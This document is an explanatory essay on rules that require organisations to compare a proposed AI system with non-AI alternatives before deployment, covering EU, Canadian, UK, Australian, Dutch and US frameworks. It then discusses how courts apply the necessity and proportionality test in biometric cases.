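# Requiring a non-AI alternative analysis before deployment, and what it achieves

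## What the analysis is and which rules ask for it

In an alternative analysis, an organisation compares a proposed AI system with at least one other way of doing the same job, and records the comparison before deploying the system. Several governments now expect one, mostly from their own departments and usually as one or two questions in a longer form. The concern is that a team can show that an AI system works without finding out whether something cheaper, safer or simpler would have worked as well. Such a system may be a harmful deployment, meaning one that leaves people worse off than a feasible alternative would have for a similar benefit. The rules range from a box to fill in on a template to a legal ground for forbidding the system.

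A non-AI alternative is any way to achieve the same purpose without the proposed system. A full list would include doing nothing, keeping the present process, improving it, adding staff, and using a simple rule, formula or piece of ordinary software. Doing nothing means keeping the present process, unless the AI system would do a job that nobody does now.

Suppose a town council receives 400 repair requests a week from its tenants and handles them in order of arrival, so a dead boiler can wait behind a dripping tap. A supplier offers an AI tool that reads each message and ranks it by urgency. The council could buy the tool, keep the current queue, hire a clerk to read every message as it comes in, or add one compulsory question to the online form ("Do you have heating, water and electricity?") and move every "no" to the top. An alternative analysis would compare these four options by estimating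 how many urgent repairs would wait more than a day under each, what it would cost, how many tenants it would wrongly send to the back, and how much personal data it would need. The current queue is the baseline against which the council measures the tool's results. The extra question might capture most of the benefit for almost no money, or it might fail because tenants tick the wrong box, and the council would have to check to find out.

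Rules on AI also use "alternative" to mean a back-up process for when the system is down, or a choice for the person affected, such as the right of job candidates in New York City to request a different selection process instead of an automated one. Both apply after the organisation has decided to use the system, so neither tests that decision.

### Impact assessments

Most of the rules place the comparison inside an impact assessment, a structured document that a project's owners write before the project goes ahead, covering its expected effects and safeguards. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) describes three phases that such assessments share. The team first plans and scopes the work, describing the product and its setting. It then identifies the risks and estimates how badly they could affect people. Finally, it chooses measures to prevent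 or reduce those risks and tests whether they work. The team repeats the process when the technology or the setting changes.

Two kinds of impact assessment matter most in Europe. EU and UK data protection law requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for high-risk uses of personal data. The EU AI Act requires some organisations that use high-risk AI to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA). The FRIA grew out of the human rights impact assessments that companies have carried out on projects such as mines.

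This method doesn't require a team to consider alternatives. A team can list a system's risks, attach a safeguard to each and sign the document without discussing whether to do something else. Whether a rule requires the comparison therefore depends on its exact wording.

### Three strengths of duty

Some rules require an organisation only to record whether it considered alternatives. Others require it to justify choosing the AI system over them, and a few require it to reject the system if a less intrusive option would do.

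The duty to record alternatives is the lightest. British central government bodies publish descriptions of their algorithmic tools using a standard template, which has a field headed "Alternatives considered". A body that considered none need only say so. The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is similarly light, recommending only that organisations take non-AI options into account.

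A duty to justify requires officials to argue for their choice. The New Zealand government's *Algorithm impact assessment questionnaire* has officials explain how the algorithm will differ from the status quo, how it is "a better alternative", and whether it is "the best solution for the issue". The wording of the second part assumes the algorithm is better and leaves no obvious room for an official who thinks it is worse. Canada, Australia and the United States have equally demanding questions.

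Only a duty to refuse a project can by itself end one. In Europe, that duty comes from the necessity test in data protection and human rights law. A measure that intrudes on a right fails the test if a less intrusive one would achieve the same aim.

A mild question that officials must answer in public may have more effect than a strict test that nobody enforces. The table therefore lists each rule's trigger, publication duty and sanction alongside its wording.

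| Rule | Words on alternatives | Who and when | Publication | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35(7)(b) and Recital 39 (refuse) | "necessity and proportionality"; "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means" | Any organisation, before a high-risk use of personal data | None | Fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; regulators can ban the processing |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | None | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers, before first use | Notice to a regulator; public bodies also register a summary | Left to member states |
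| Canada, Algorithmic Impact Assessment (record and justify) | "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" | Federal departments that automate administrative decisions, at design and again before launch | Full results online | Measures under the Financial Administration Act |
| UK, Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (record) | "Alternatives considered" | Central government bodies with tools that shape public decisions or deal with the public | Full record online | None automatic |
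| Australia, AI impact assessment (record and justify) | "Briefly outline non-AI alternatives" | Federal agencies with in-scope uses, from design to deployment | None for the assessment; internal register | None named in the requirements |
| Netherlands, FRAIA (refuse, as guidance) | A step on necessity and subsidiarity | Public bodies considering an algorithm | None | None of its own |
| NIST framework, MANAGE 2.1 (record) | "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" | Voluntary | None | None |
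| US memo M-24-10, 2024 to 2025 (justify) | "as compared to alternative strategies" | Federal agencies, before safety-impacting or rights-impacting uses | Inventory of uses; waivers | Agency must stop using the system |
| US memo M-25-21, since April 2025 (justify) | "as compared to existing agency processes" | Federal agencies, before high-impact uses | Inventory of uses; summaries of waivers | Agency must stop using the system |

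### European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, does not mention alternatives to AI, but its necessity requirement creates a duty to consider them. Under Article 35(7)(b), a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) must assess "the necessity and proportionality of the processing operations in relation to the purposes". Under Recital 39, organisations should process personal data only if the purpose "could not reasonably be fulfilled by other means". Recitals form a law's preamble and guide judges in interpreting the binding articles, but are not binding themselves.

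This is the strictest wording in the table, but it applies only to the use of personal data, whatever technology does the processing. An AI system that needs no personal data is not covered. Where the AI tool and the manual process would use the same data, the comparison may show little difference between them. The council's repair tool reads messages that a clerk would otherwise read, so the council could judge the tool necessary enough in its DPIA without examining the one-question form. The test is most demanding for systems that collect something new and sensitive, such as face scans.

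Regulators don't see most DPIAs either. An organisation must consult its data protection authority beforehand only if a high risk remains after safeguards. Otherwise, as Mantelero notes, there is outside control only if an authority acts on its own initiative or someone sues.

Article 27 of the AI Act, which creates the FRIA, does not mention alternatives. A deployer, the Act's word for an organisation that uses an AI system, must describe the process in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, the groups of people the system is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, the arrangements for human oversight, and the measures it will take if the risks materialise. It can complete every item without comparing the system to anything else.

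Mantelero argues that the duty goes further than this list. He reasons that because EU law protects fundamental rights so strongly, the assessment must influence design rather than serve as a final check, and its planning phase must first settle whether the AI option is legally acceptable. He calls the need for an AI system, as against other solutions, the key question. This is a plausible reading of the Act's purpose, but it remains a scholar's interpretation, and the text supports a deployer who completes only the six items. Mantelero himself regards the omission of detail from the final text as a mistaken attempt to lighten the burden on deployers. Article 27(4) still brings in the comparison in many cases, because it makes the FRIA complement any DPIA that the deployer must also write. Where the system uses personal data, the necessity assessment comes in through the DPIA.

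The adopted text also requires a FRIA in fewer cases than the European Parliament wanted. Parliament's version covered nearly all high-risk systems, except those in critical infrastructure. The final Act covers only public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Deployers must notify the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for the Act, of the results. The Act sets no specific fine for skipping the assessment and leaves penalties to member states. Mantelero warns that some may exempt their own public bodies, as Spain has done with data protection fines.

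The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the start date for Article 27. In its Digital Omnibus package of November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems of this kind. Deployers therefore need to check the date in the Act as amended rather than rely on commentary from 2024.

### Canada

Canada has the most developed question about non-AI alternatives, and its officials have explained in writing why they added it. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, issued the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019. The directive covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision about a client. Departments must complete a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, for each system. At first the questionnaire had boxes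 for the business reasons behind a project, such as lower costs, but nothing on whether the project was needed.

*Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, identified this as a gap. They cited a government briefing for 2019–20 which found that about 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI, with more than 300 projects under way. They observed that adoption had not always followed a clear need, and that automation had become popular as an innovation in itself. They wanted departments to publish their reasons for automating, so that outsiders could debate them and judges reviewing a decision could take them into account.

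They also deliberately proposed questions for project leads to reflect on instead of a binding requirement. A binding requirement would need general criteria for when automation is justified, and they thought such criteria would be hard to define and apply consistently. Their draft referred to "manual processes", which became "non-automated processes" in the final questionnaire. According to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023), the amendments that added the questions on reasons for automation took effect on 25 April 2023. New systems had until October 2023 to comply, and existing ones had until April 2024.

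The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) gives the current wording of the tool's questions on alternatives. Item 2.11 is "Have alternative non-automated processes been considered?" Only departments that answer "Yes" must explain, in item 2.11.1, why they identified automation as "the preferred option", so a department that considered no alternatives has less to write. Item 2.12 covers the consequence of not deploying the system. Its five ready-made answers all describe a loss, such as a service that would be slower, more expensive or impossible to deliver. A team that expects little to change must choose "Other" and explain in its own words.

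The term "non-automated" also excludes simple rule-based software, which the directive treats as automation, so item 2.11 doesn't cover a comparison between a machine-learning model and a ten-line formula. A later item, on why the team chose its model, comes closer. However, the same section of the questionnaire requires departments to state their current performance against their service targets and the change they expect from the system. These answers provide a baseline, and a department that gives them properly has done a good part of an alternative analysis.

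The answer on alternatives has little, if any, effect on the score. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, in its May 2026 version, has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 questions on safeguards. A project's share of the 169 points places it in one of four impact levels, each about 25 percentage points wide, and strong safeguards take 15% off the score. The ten scored questions about the project as a whole, which include the reasons for automation, account for at most 22 points, or 13% of the total. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that sorts employment insurance claims, completed on an earlier version, lists the points for each answer. Answering "Yes" on alternatives added nothing. Answering that the service would be slow or inefficient without the system added two points,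 which is little more than one percentage point on the current scale. Since the risk questions can only add points, a "Yes" based on a careful comparison scores zero, just as a "Yes" with nothing behind it does.

The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group that studied the Canadian scoring, reports that officials set each question's points by judging how important it is relative to the others. The scoring therefore reflects their view of what makes a system risky, and skipping a cheaper option counts for little or nothing in that view.

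A higher level brings more safeguards and requires more senior approval, but no score automatically stops a project. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, systems at Levels I and II need no special approval, a Level III system needs approval from the department's deputy head, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board. Ministers could reject a Level IV system, but the directive does not tie their decision to the answer on alternatives.

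The Canadian rule's publication requirement has some force. Departments must release the final results online before a system goes into production. The 2023 amendments tightened this requirement because some departments had published only after launch. The directive allows penalties ranging from extra training to financial penalties for individuals, but Bitar and colleagues wrote that the Secretariat had not taken any disciplinary action under it at the time of the review. The assessment also takes modest effort. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page listed the time needed for an earlier version, with around 80 questions, as 35 minutes or more.

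### Britain, Australia, the Netherlands and NIST

Britain relies on publication alone. Under the UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025), ministries and many of their agencies must publish a record, or show how they plan to, for tools that significantly influence decisions with public effect or that deal directly with the public. The template places "Alternatives considered" near a field on the previous process, so a reader may find the rejected options and the baseline together. Officials who seek approval for large or risky spending must explain how they are meeting the commitment, but a "no" does not lead to automatic rejection.

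Australia's version is newer and, as written, better designed. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025), officials first describe the problem without saying how they plan to fix it or use AI. They must then "briefly outline non-AI alternatives that could address the problem", which the guidance notes may be cheaper, safer or more reliable. The order matters because a team that defines its problem as a lack of AI has already ruled out every other solution. Two items later, the team sets out the expected benefits, and its qualitative analysis should consider whether AI is a good fit for the task compared with the non-AI alternatives.

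An agency must carry out the assessment if, among other triggers, the AI could cause more than insignificant harm, will materially influence administrative decisions, or uses personal or security-classified data. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* requirements, agencies must start the assessment at the design stage and finish it before deployment. They have until 15 December 2026 to begin assessing new uses and until 30 April 2027 to deal with existing ones. They may use their own process if it includes all the provisions of the official tool. An agency must bring any inherently high-risk use before a board or senior executive, and must report it to the Digital Transformation Agency when deciding to deploy it. The assessment stays inside the agency, so outsiders have no routine way to see which alternatives it outlined.

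The Dutch Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment, or FRAIA, is a discussion guide for government teams. Three of its parts follow the stages of deciding on an algorithm, and the fourth deals with fundamental rights (Government of the Netherlands, 2022). The fourth part takes the team through the steps of a proportionality test, including necessity and subsidiarity, the principle that a less intrusive means should be used first where one exists. This is in substance the refuse standard, taken from the courts and applied by a project team, but FRAIA is only guidance and carries no penalty. Mantelero treats it as a possible model for the opening phase of a FRIA and grants that its order of why, what and how can help a team reach a decision. However, he thinks the order does not fully fit a FRIA, because effects on rights run through all three stages and risk management is usually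 circular rather than linear. He also objects that FRAIA does not link matters such as data quality and security to the particular rights at stake.

NIST puts more emphasis on alternatives as a way to control risk. Under item MANAGE 2.1 of its 2023 framework, organisations should consider "viable non-AI alternative systems, approaches, or methods" along with the resources needed to manage AI risks, to reduce the size or likelihood of harm. An organisation that finds a system too expensive to make safe is supposed to look for an alternative, but the item does not strongly encourage one that can afford the safeguards to ask whether it needs the system.

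### The United States: two memos in thirteen months

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees US federal agencies' spending and management, also instructs them on AI. OMB released memo M-24-10 on 28 March 2024, finalizing a draft from the previous November, according to *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI* (2024), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. On 3 April 2025, under a new administration, OMB issued M-25-21, which "rescinds and replaces" the earlier memo, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025). In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) treats both memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into structures and procedures that officials can follow.

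Both memos require an impact assessment that documents the AI's purpose and expected benefit, but they differ in what the agency must compare that benefit with. Under M-24-10, the agency had to show that AI was "better suited to accomplish the relevant task as compared to alternative strategies". Under M-25-21, agencies assess costs, customer experience and other positive outcomes "as compared to existing agency processes", so the existing process is the only alternative they must consider.

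If the council were a federal agency, the 2024 wording would have required it to consider the compulsory question on the repair form as a non-AI alternative. The 2025 wording would require it to show only that the AI tool beats first come, first served, which ranks emergencies so poorly that almost any method would beat it. The test is therefore easier to pass when the present process is worse, and agencies looking for AI tools often have poor processes.

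The change is smaller than it looks. The 2024 clause was a "should", and it applied to the qualitative analysis that agencies were to provide where they could not quantify the benefit. An agency with good metrics could argue that it did not have to compare alternatives. (The Australian guidance likewise asks for the comparison only in qualitative analysis.) An existing process is also easier to compare against, because an agency can measure its costs, error rates and waiting times but can only guess how an untried strategy would perform. And M-25-21 still has agencies document the potential impacts of "using or not using AI", so they still have to consider the option of doing nothing.

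The memos also differ in the uses they cover. The 2024 text had separate categories for AI that affected people's safety and AI that affected their rights. The 2025 text has a single "high-impact" category for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. In *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, from the privacy association IAPP, the policy analyst Quinn Anex-Reis expected agencies to find this much easier because they now make only one determination. Small, short pilots and the intelligence agencies are exempt. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement, including the impact assessment, after finding in writing that it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

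Both memos carry a sanction, at least in form. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document their compliance with M-25-21's minimum practices, and an agency must safely discontinue any high-impact system that falls short. But this duty applies to missing paperwork, and an assessment that finds the existing process would do as well still counts as complete. The public sees an annual inventory of uses and a summary of each waiver. OMB's later *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify certain listed uses to OMB in bulk but still requires them to report every high-impact use individually. It concerns the inventory and does not change M-25-21's requirement to compare AI with existing processes.

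### When to put the question

Most of these rules don't specify when in a project the team should make the comparison. Mantelero proposes that the team consider alternatives twice during a FRIA. Immediately after the general description of the system, the team would decide whether it needs AI at all, given the likely benefits and risks. He points to the Canadian questions as a model for this stage and suggests a simple table of strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats as one way to work through it. At the end, when the team knows what harms it expects, it would judge whether options without AI would carry a lower risk "while achieving the same results".

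At the start of a project, a team can still change course easily but knows little about the system's risks. By the end it knows much more but has usually spent money. Canada comes nearest to the proposal, because departments must complete the whole questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before production. However, they have to publish only the second version, as the final result, so readers cannot tell from it whether the answer on alternatives changed.

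Mantelero's closing question also requires an alternative to achieve "the same results", and this condition can decide the outcome. It would rule out a manual process that catches 95% as many urgent cases as the AI system with none of the intrusion, so the AI system would be chosen by default. The project team has every reason to be strict about how nearly equal an alternative must be, and courts applying the necessity test have had to settle that question.

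## The legal test of the least intrusive means

Mantelero's condition that an alternative must achieve "the same results" echoes proportionality, which judges in Europe, Canada and many other places use to decide whether a measure that limits a right is lawful. One step is the necessity test, and judges have never fully agreed on how well a less intrusive measure must work to rule out the proposed one. Few alternatives can match a new system exactly, but if working nearly as well is enough, someone has to decide how close the alternative must come.

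### The four steps and where they come from

A judge who applies proportionality checks four things in order, and a measure that fails at any step is unlawful:

1. The measure pursues a legitimate aim, such as preventing fraud.
2. It is suitable, meaning that it helps to reach the aim. Canadian judges call this a rational connection.
3. It is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would serve the aim.
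4. It strikes a fair balance, meaning that the gain is worth the harm to the right. Lawyers often call this proportionality in the strict sense.

An AI system that works at all will usually be used for a legitimate aim and help achieve it, so most disputes would be about necessity and balance.

German judges developed the method. Prussian administrative courts used an early form of it in the late nineteenth century to restrain the police, and the Federal Constitutional Court later applied it to legislation. In its 1958 Pharmacy judgment, the court struck down Bavarian limits on opening new pharmacies. Bavaria feared that too much competition would endanger public health, but the court held that the state could deal with that danger by regulating how pharmacists work. A 1980 case shows the necessity step more simply. A regulation banned sweets that looked like chocolate but were mostly puffed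 rice, because shoppers might buy them by mistake. The court held that a compulsory label would protect shoppers equally well and restrict producers less, so the ban failed the test.

The Supreme Court of Canada arrived at much the same test in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), to decide which limits on rights are "reasonable" under the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. David Oakes faced a law that treated anyone in possession of a narcotic as a trafficker unless they proved otherwise. According to LawNow, a Canadian legal magazine, the law failed at the second step because possessing a very small amount of a drug does not suggest an intent to sell it. The court therefore never had to compare the law with a milder one.

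Canada's necessity test requires a measure to impair the right "as little as possible". According to a summary from Simon Fraser University, the Supreme Court of Canada softened this requirement within months of setting it. In *R. v. Edwards Books & Art*, the court allowed legislatures a reasonable margin instead of holding them to a "precise line", and it later referred to a "margin of appreciation", meaning room for lawmakers to choose how far to limit a right.

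EU law has the same structure. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights permits limits on rights only if they are necessary and genuinely meet an objective of general interest. The GDPR's necessity wording is part of this legal tradition, so court rulings on necessity show what an organisation's DPIA should contain.

### A strict version and a tolerant one

Write E for how well an option serves the aim and I for how far it intrudes on the right. In the strict version, a measure M fails if there is a feasible option A for which

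E(A) ≥ E(M) and I(A) < I(M).

The first half is the equal effectiveness condition. The tolerant version relaxes it by a set allowance, t. M then fails if

E(A) ≥ E(M) − t and I(A) < I(M).

Setting t at zero gives the strict version again.

Suppose an examination board has to check the identity of 2,000 candidates as they enter a hall, because some people pay others to sit the exam for them. It can use a computer to match every face against a stored photograph, have staff check every candidate's ID card, or have staff question a few candidates chosen at random. The table shows what happens when the board proposes each option.

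| Option | Impostors caught per 100 | Intrusion | Strict version | Tolerance of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face matching | 97 | High: a biometric template of every candidate | Passes | Fails |
| Staff check ID cards | 94 | Medium: staff look at every card | Passes | Passes |
| Spot checks | 60 | Low: most candidates walk in | Passes | Passes |

Face matching passes the strict version of the test because no alternative catches 97. With a tolerance of five, an alternative has to catch only 92, and face matching fails because the ID checks catch at least that many. The ID checks pass with the same tolerance because spot checks fall far short of the 89 needed to replace them.

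Under the strict version of the test, all three options pass, because each more intrusive option is also more effective. An option fails only if another is at least as effective and less intrusive. The option that scores highest on the chosen measure of success therefore always passes, however intrusive it is and however small its lead. This is a serious weakness when judging AI systems, because an organisation usually proposes one for its slightly higher score on some measure.

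The tolerant version catches this case but needs a number, and the law doesn't set one. At a tolerance of two, face matching passes again. At forty, even spot checks would defeat it. Applying the tolerance repeatedly can also lead to much less effective options. Suppose the board had further options that caught 90, 86 and 82, each slightly less intrusive than the last. ID checks would defeat face matching, the option at 90 would defeat ID checks, and so on down to 82. A judge can prevent this by always measuring the tolerance from the most effective option, so that nothing below 92 counts.

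Percentages also don't show how many more impostors face matching would catch. If 20 of the 2,000 candidates are impostors, face matching would catch 19.4 of them on average and ID checks 18.8. The board would be taking 2,000 face templates to catch an average of 0.6 more impostors per sitting, or more than 3,300 templates for each additional impostor caught.

Rewording the aim can reverse the result even when the figures stay the same. If the aim is to catch as many impostors as possible, face matching passes the strict version. If the aim is to catch at least nine in ten, face matching and ID checks both achieve it, so they count as equally effective and face matching fails even the strict version. Suppose the board also requires everyone to be inside within half an hour. A card check takes 30 seconds and a face match takes 6, and the board has ten staff or ten cameras. The cameras would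 finish in 20 minutes and the staff in 100, so face matching passes whatever the tolerance on impostors. But 34 staff could check all the cards in time, and the board would miss this option if it left extra staff off its list. The organisation normally writes both the aim and the list of options, so it can settle the outcome before anyone applies the test.

### Passports, cameras and identity cards in the EU Court

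The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) interprets EU law for national courts and can strike down EU legislation. Its wording on equal effectiveness has become stricter, but the wording alone does not explain the outcomes of its cases.

The CJEU's *Michael Schwarz v Stadt Bochum* (2013) concerned an EU regulation that puts two fingerprints in every passport. The city of Bochum refused Michael Schwarz a passport because he would not give his fingerprints. He argued that fingerprint matching was too inaccurate because it let some impostors through and turned some genuine holders away. The court held that it was enough for matching to significantly reduce the chance of accepting an impostor, compared with not using it, even if it was not wholly reliable. It added that a mismatch would lead only to a closer check, not to automatic refusal at the border.

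On necessity, the CJEU said that lawmakers must consider measures that interfere less but "still contribute effectively" to the aim, which is closer to the tolerant version of the test than the strict one. The only real alternative anyone had raised was an iris scan, but nothing in the file suggested that it was less intrusive, and the technology was less advanced and considerably more expensive. The court therefore knew of no measure that was both "sufficiently effective" and less of a threat to privacy, and it upheld the fingerprint requirement.

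This reasoning favours whoever proposes the technology in two ways. First, the court compared fingerprinting with not using fingerprints at all, but required an alternative to compare well with fingerprinting, so the test is easier for a new system to pass than for its rivals. Second, the court considered only the alternative the parties had put forward, another biometric technology. The alternatives it weighed did not include the obvious low-tech option of having border staff check passport photographs more closely.

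The CJEU's *TK v Asociația de Proprietari bloc M5A-ScaraA* (2019) was about an apartment building in Romania. Vandals had repeatedly damaged the lift and thieves had broken into flats, so the owners' association installed three cameras in the common areas. A resident, TK, objected. Here the court used stricter wording, requiring the national judge to check that the aim "cannot reasonably be as effectively achieved by other means" that restrict rights less. The association had good evidence of this, because it had fitted an intercom and magnetic card entry system and the crimes had continued. The court left the final decision to the Romanian judges but indicated that the association seemed to have taken proportionality into account.

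The court also said that the association must examine narrower ways of using the cameras, such as filming only at night or outside working hours, and must block or obscure images of areas that need no surveillance. An organisation that has ruled out every non-AI alternative must therefore still compare the full system with a more limited version of it. *The CJEU is Always Watching*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, points out that the judges presented night-only filming as an option to consider, not a requirement.

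The strict wording appeared in its fullest form in 2024, in a case about fingerprints on national identity cards. A German citizen had refused to give his fingerprints to the city of Wiesbaden, and the local administrative court doubted that the EU regulation requiring them was valid. *CJEU Case C-61/22 / Judgment* (2024), in extracts published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, sets out the local court's reasons. The rule would affect up to 370 million people. The EU's data protection supervisor had noted that member states detected only 38,870 fraudulent cards between 2013 and 2017, and that the number was falling.

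The judges asked whether the aims "could not reasonably be achieved in an equally effective manner" by less intrusive means. They held that a facial image alone would be less effective than an image plus two fingerprints, because age, illness or surgery can change a face. They also rejected storing only some characteristic points of each fingerprint, partly because the regulation also aimed to let every member state's equipment read every card. As in the exam hall, an additional aim ruled out an alternative. The judges did not say how much less effective the facial image alone would be, and the strict version of the test did not require them to.

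The CJEU's press release, *The mandatory insertion in identity cards of two fingerprints is compatible* (2024), also reports that the regulation was invalid because the EU had adopted it on the wrong legal basis. The court kept it in force until the end of 2026 at the latest, to give lawmakers time to replace it. The court rejected the privacy objection. heise online's *Wiesbaden Administrative Court* reports that when the case returned to Wiesbaden, the German judges dismissed the claim because the CJEU's ruling bound them.

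The CJEU did not reject a technology in any of these three cases on the ground that a less intrusive one would do. The case on the owners' cameras came closest, because the Romanian judges could still rule against the cameras. The strict wording is still in use. The CJEU's *Monthly case law digest June 2026* (2026) includes a tax case on fuel warehouses in which national judges must look for "less restrictive but equally effective means". It also includes a case on unlawfully obtained evidence in which the court found that no other measure would serve the aim "as effectively".

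The evidence case, *NTH Haustechnik*, also clarified how proportionality relates to data minimisation, the GDPR principle that organisations should use only the data they need. According to the digest, data minimisation ensures that the choice of some data over other data meets the conditions on aim and necessity, while the balancing requirement comes from reading several GDPR provisions together. A DPIA that covers only data minimisation therefore omits the balancing part of the test.

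### "Strictly necessary": police biometrics since 2023

The CJEU has been much more demanding when police collect biometric and genetic data. Article 10 of Directive 2016/680, the EU law on personal data in policing, allows this "only where strictly necessary". These rulings do not concern AI, but many recognition systems rely on fingerprints and photographs that identify people.

This line of cases began with a woman known as V.S., whom the Bulgarian authorities accused of taking part in a criminal organisation connected with tax fraud. She refused to give fingerprints, photographs and a DNA sample for a police record. The CJEU's *The systematic collection of biometric and genetic data of any accused person* (2023) announced that police may not collect such data systematically from everyone they accuse of an intentional offence. The authority must verify and demonstrate that the collection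 is strictly necessary for a specific purpose and that a less serious interference would not achieve that purpose. The court also told the Bulgarian judges to check whether ordinary civil status data, such as a name and date of birth, would be enough, which is similar to asking whether an ID card would be enough in an exam hall.

The Bulgarian judges went back to the CJEU to ask whether they could do this assessment themselves when the police asked them to enforce a collection, since national law did not require the police to do it. In November 2024 the CJEU said no. The assessment belongs to the authority, and a court cannot make up for a law that fails to require it. The reasoning applies to other settings too. Only people who refuse end up before a judge, so the authority's own comparison is the only protection for those who consent.

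A Czech case in November 2025 concerned fingerprints, photographs and a DNA sample that police had taken from a former deputy minister whom they accused of misconduct in office. MediaLaws' *Case C-57/23 (Policejní presidium)* explains that Czech law was upheld because it allowed but did not require police to collect the data, and because Czech courts had added criteria such as the seriousness of the offence and the person's criminal history. National law may therefore allow collection from any suspect, provided that police do not collect automatically from all of them. The economic nature of the offence did not by itself rule out strict necessity.

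The CJEU then suggested a less intrusive method itself, which it had not done in Michael Schwarz's case. It said police should, as far as possible, analyse only parts of the DNA that are not known to reveal ethnicity or genetic disease. MediaLaws welcomes the attempt but notes that the judges did not justify their choice, and that the method had not been mentioned by the Advocate General, the adviser who gives an opinion before the judges rule. Judges who look for alternatives on their own initiative make the test stronger, but they may be choosing among technologies they know little about.

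The most recent major ruling is *Comdribus*, of 19 March 2026. French police detained a man, HW, over a demonstration in Paris. According to eucrim's *ECJ Clarifies Limits on Police Collection of Suspects' Biometrics*, he gave them his identity but refused to be fingerprinted or photographed. A Paris court acquitted him over the demonstration but fined him €300 for the refusal. The CJEU held that reasonable suspicion alone does not make collecting biometric data strictly necessary (excerpted in FRA's *CJEU Case C-371/24 / Judgment*, 2026). Police must assess each case and give reasons. The CJEU's press release, *A police authority may, in a criminal investigation, collect biometric data solely* (2026), adds that the reasons may be short, and that giving them is not an excessive burden because police may not collect the data systematically anyway. If the collection was not strictly necessary,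 the penalty for refusing it is also unlawful.

These rulings come close to a legally enforceable alternative analysis. The authority must do the analysis in each case before taking the data and share its reasons with the person affected. eucrim notes that later review by a judge cannot replace those reasons. But the rulings apply only to sensitive data in policing and govern whether police may take a particular person's data. They do not require a police force to compare a face recognition system with detectives before buying the system.

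### Canada, Britain and Strasbourg

The case closest to an AI deployment is Canada's *Alberta v. Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony* (2009), which concerned a rule that every driving licence must carry a photograph. Alberta stored the photographs in a database and used face recognition to stop people from obtaining licences in other people's names. The Hutterites, a Christian community who live in rural colonies, believe that the Bible forbids them to have their pictures taken willingly. Alberta had previously exempted drivers with this objection. The colony proposed that Alberta keep the exemption and mark their licences as not valid for identification. Alberta offered a licence without a visible photograph, but still wanted a picture in the database.

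Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin, writing for the four-to-three majority that ruled for Alberta, gave the clearest judicial statement of a tolerant test. An alternative does not have to satisfy the government's objective to exactly the same degree, but it must achieve it "in a real and substantial manner". Judges should not accept a definition of the objective so exact that no alternative could meet it. She nevertheless found that the colony's proposal would significantly compromise the objective, because identity thieves could exploit any gap in the database.

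Justice Rosalie Abella disagreed with the majority about the risk of an exemption. More than 700,000 people in Alberta had no driving licence and so were not in the database, which meant that exempting about 250 Hutterites would hardly change the risk. She and the majority both accepted that an alternative may fall somewhat short of the aim, but they disagreed about what the aim was. For the majority it was a system as secure as Alberta could make it, and for Abella it was a real reduction in identity theft. An alternative can therefore still fail a test that tolerates some shortfall, even where the measured loss would be tiny.

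The UK Supreme Court adopted similar wording in *Bank Mellat v HM Treasury (No 2)* (2013). The Treasury had barred British financial firms from dealing with an Iranian bank, which it suspected of helping to finance Iran's nuclear programme. Drawing on *Oakes*, Lord Reed framed the necessity question as whether a less intrusive measure was available "without unacceptably compromising" the objective. The word "unacceptably" openly makes it a matter of judgment how much the objective may be compromised. He also warned against applying the test too strictly, quoting an American judge's remark that a judge with any imagination can think of something a little less drastic in almost any situation. Lord Reed was in the minority on the result. The majority quashed the order largely because the Treasury could not justify singling out one bank when other Iranian banks posed the same problem.

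The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg often gives the least intrusive means less weight still. In *Animal Defenders International v the United Kingdom* (2013), a campaign group was unable to show a television advertisement because British law banned all paid political advertising on television and radio. The group argued that a narrower ban would be enough. The judges held, by nine votes to eight, that the central question for a general law of this kind is whether the legislature stayed within its margin of appreciation, not whether less restrictive rules were possible. They gave considerable weight to how carefully Parliament and the British courts had examined the ban and the case for narrower ones. A recorded comparison can therefore make a court more likely to defer to a government, which gives the government a reason to compare the options properly, or at least to record a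 comparison.

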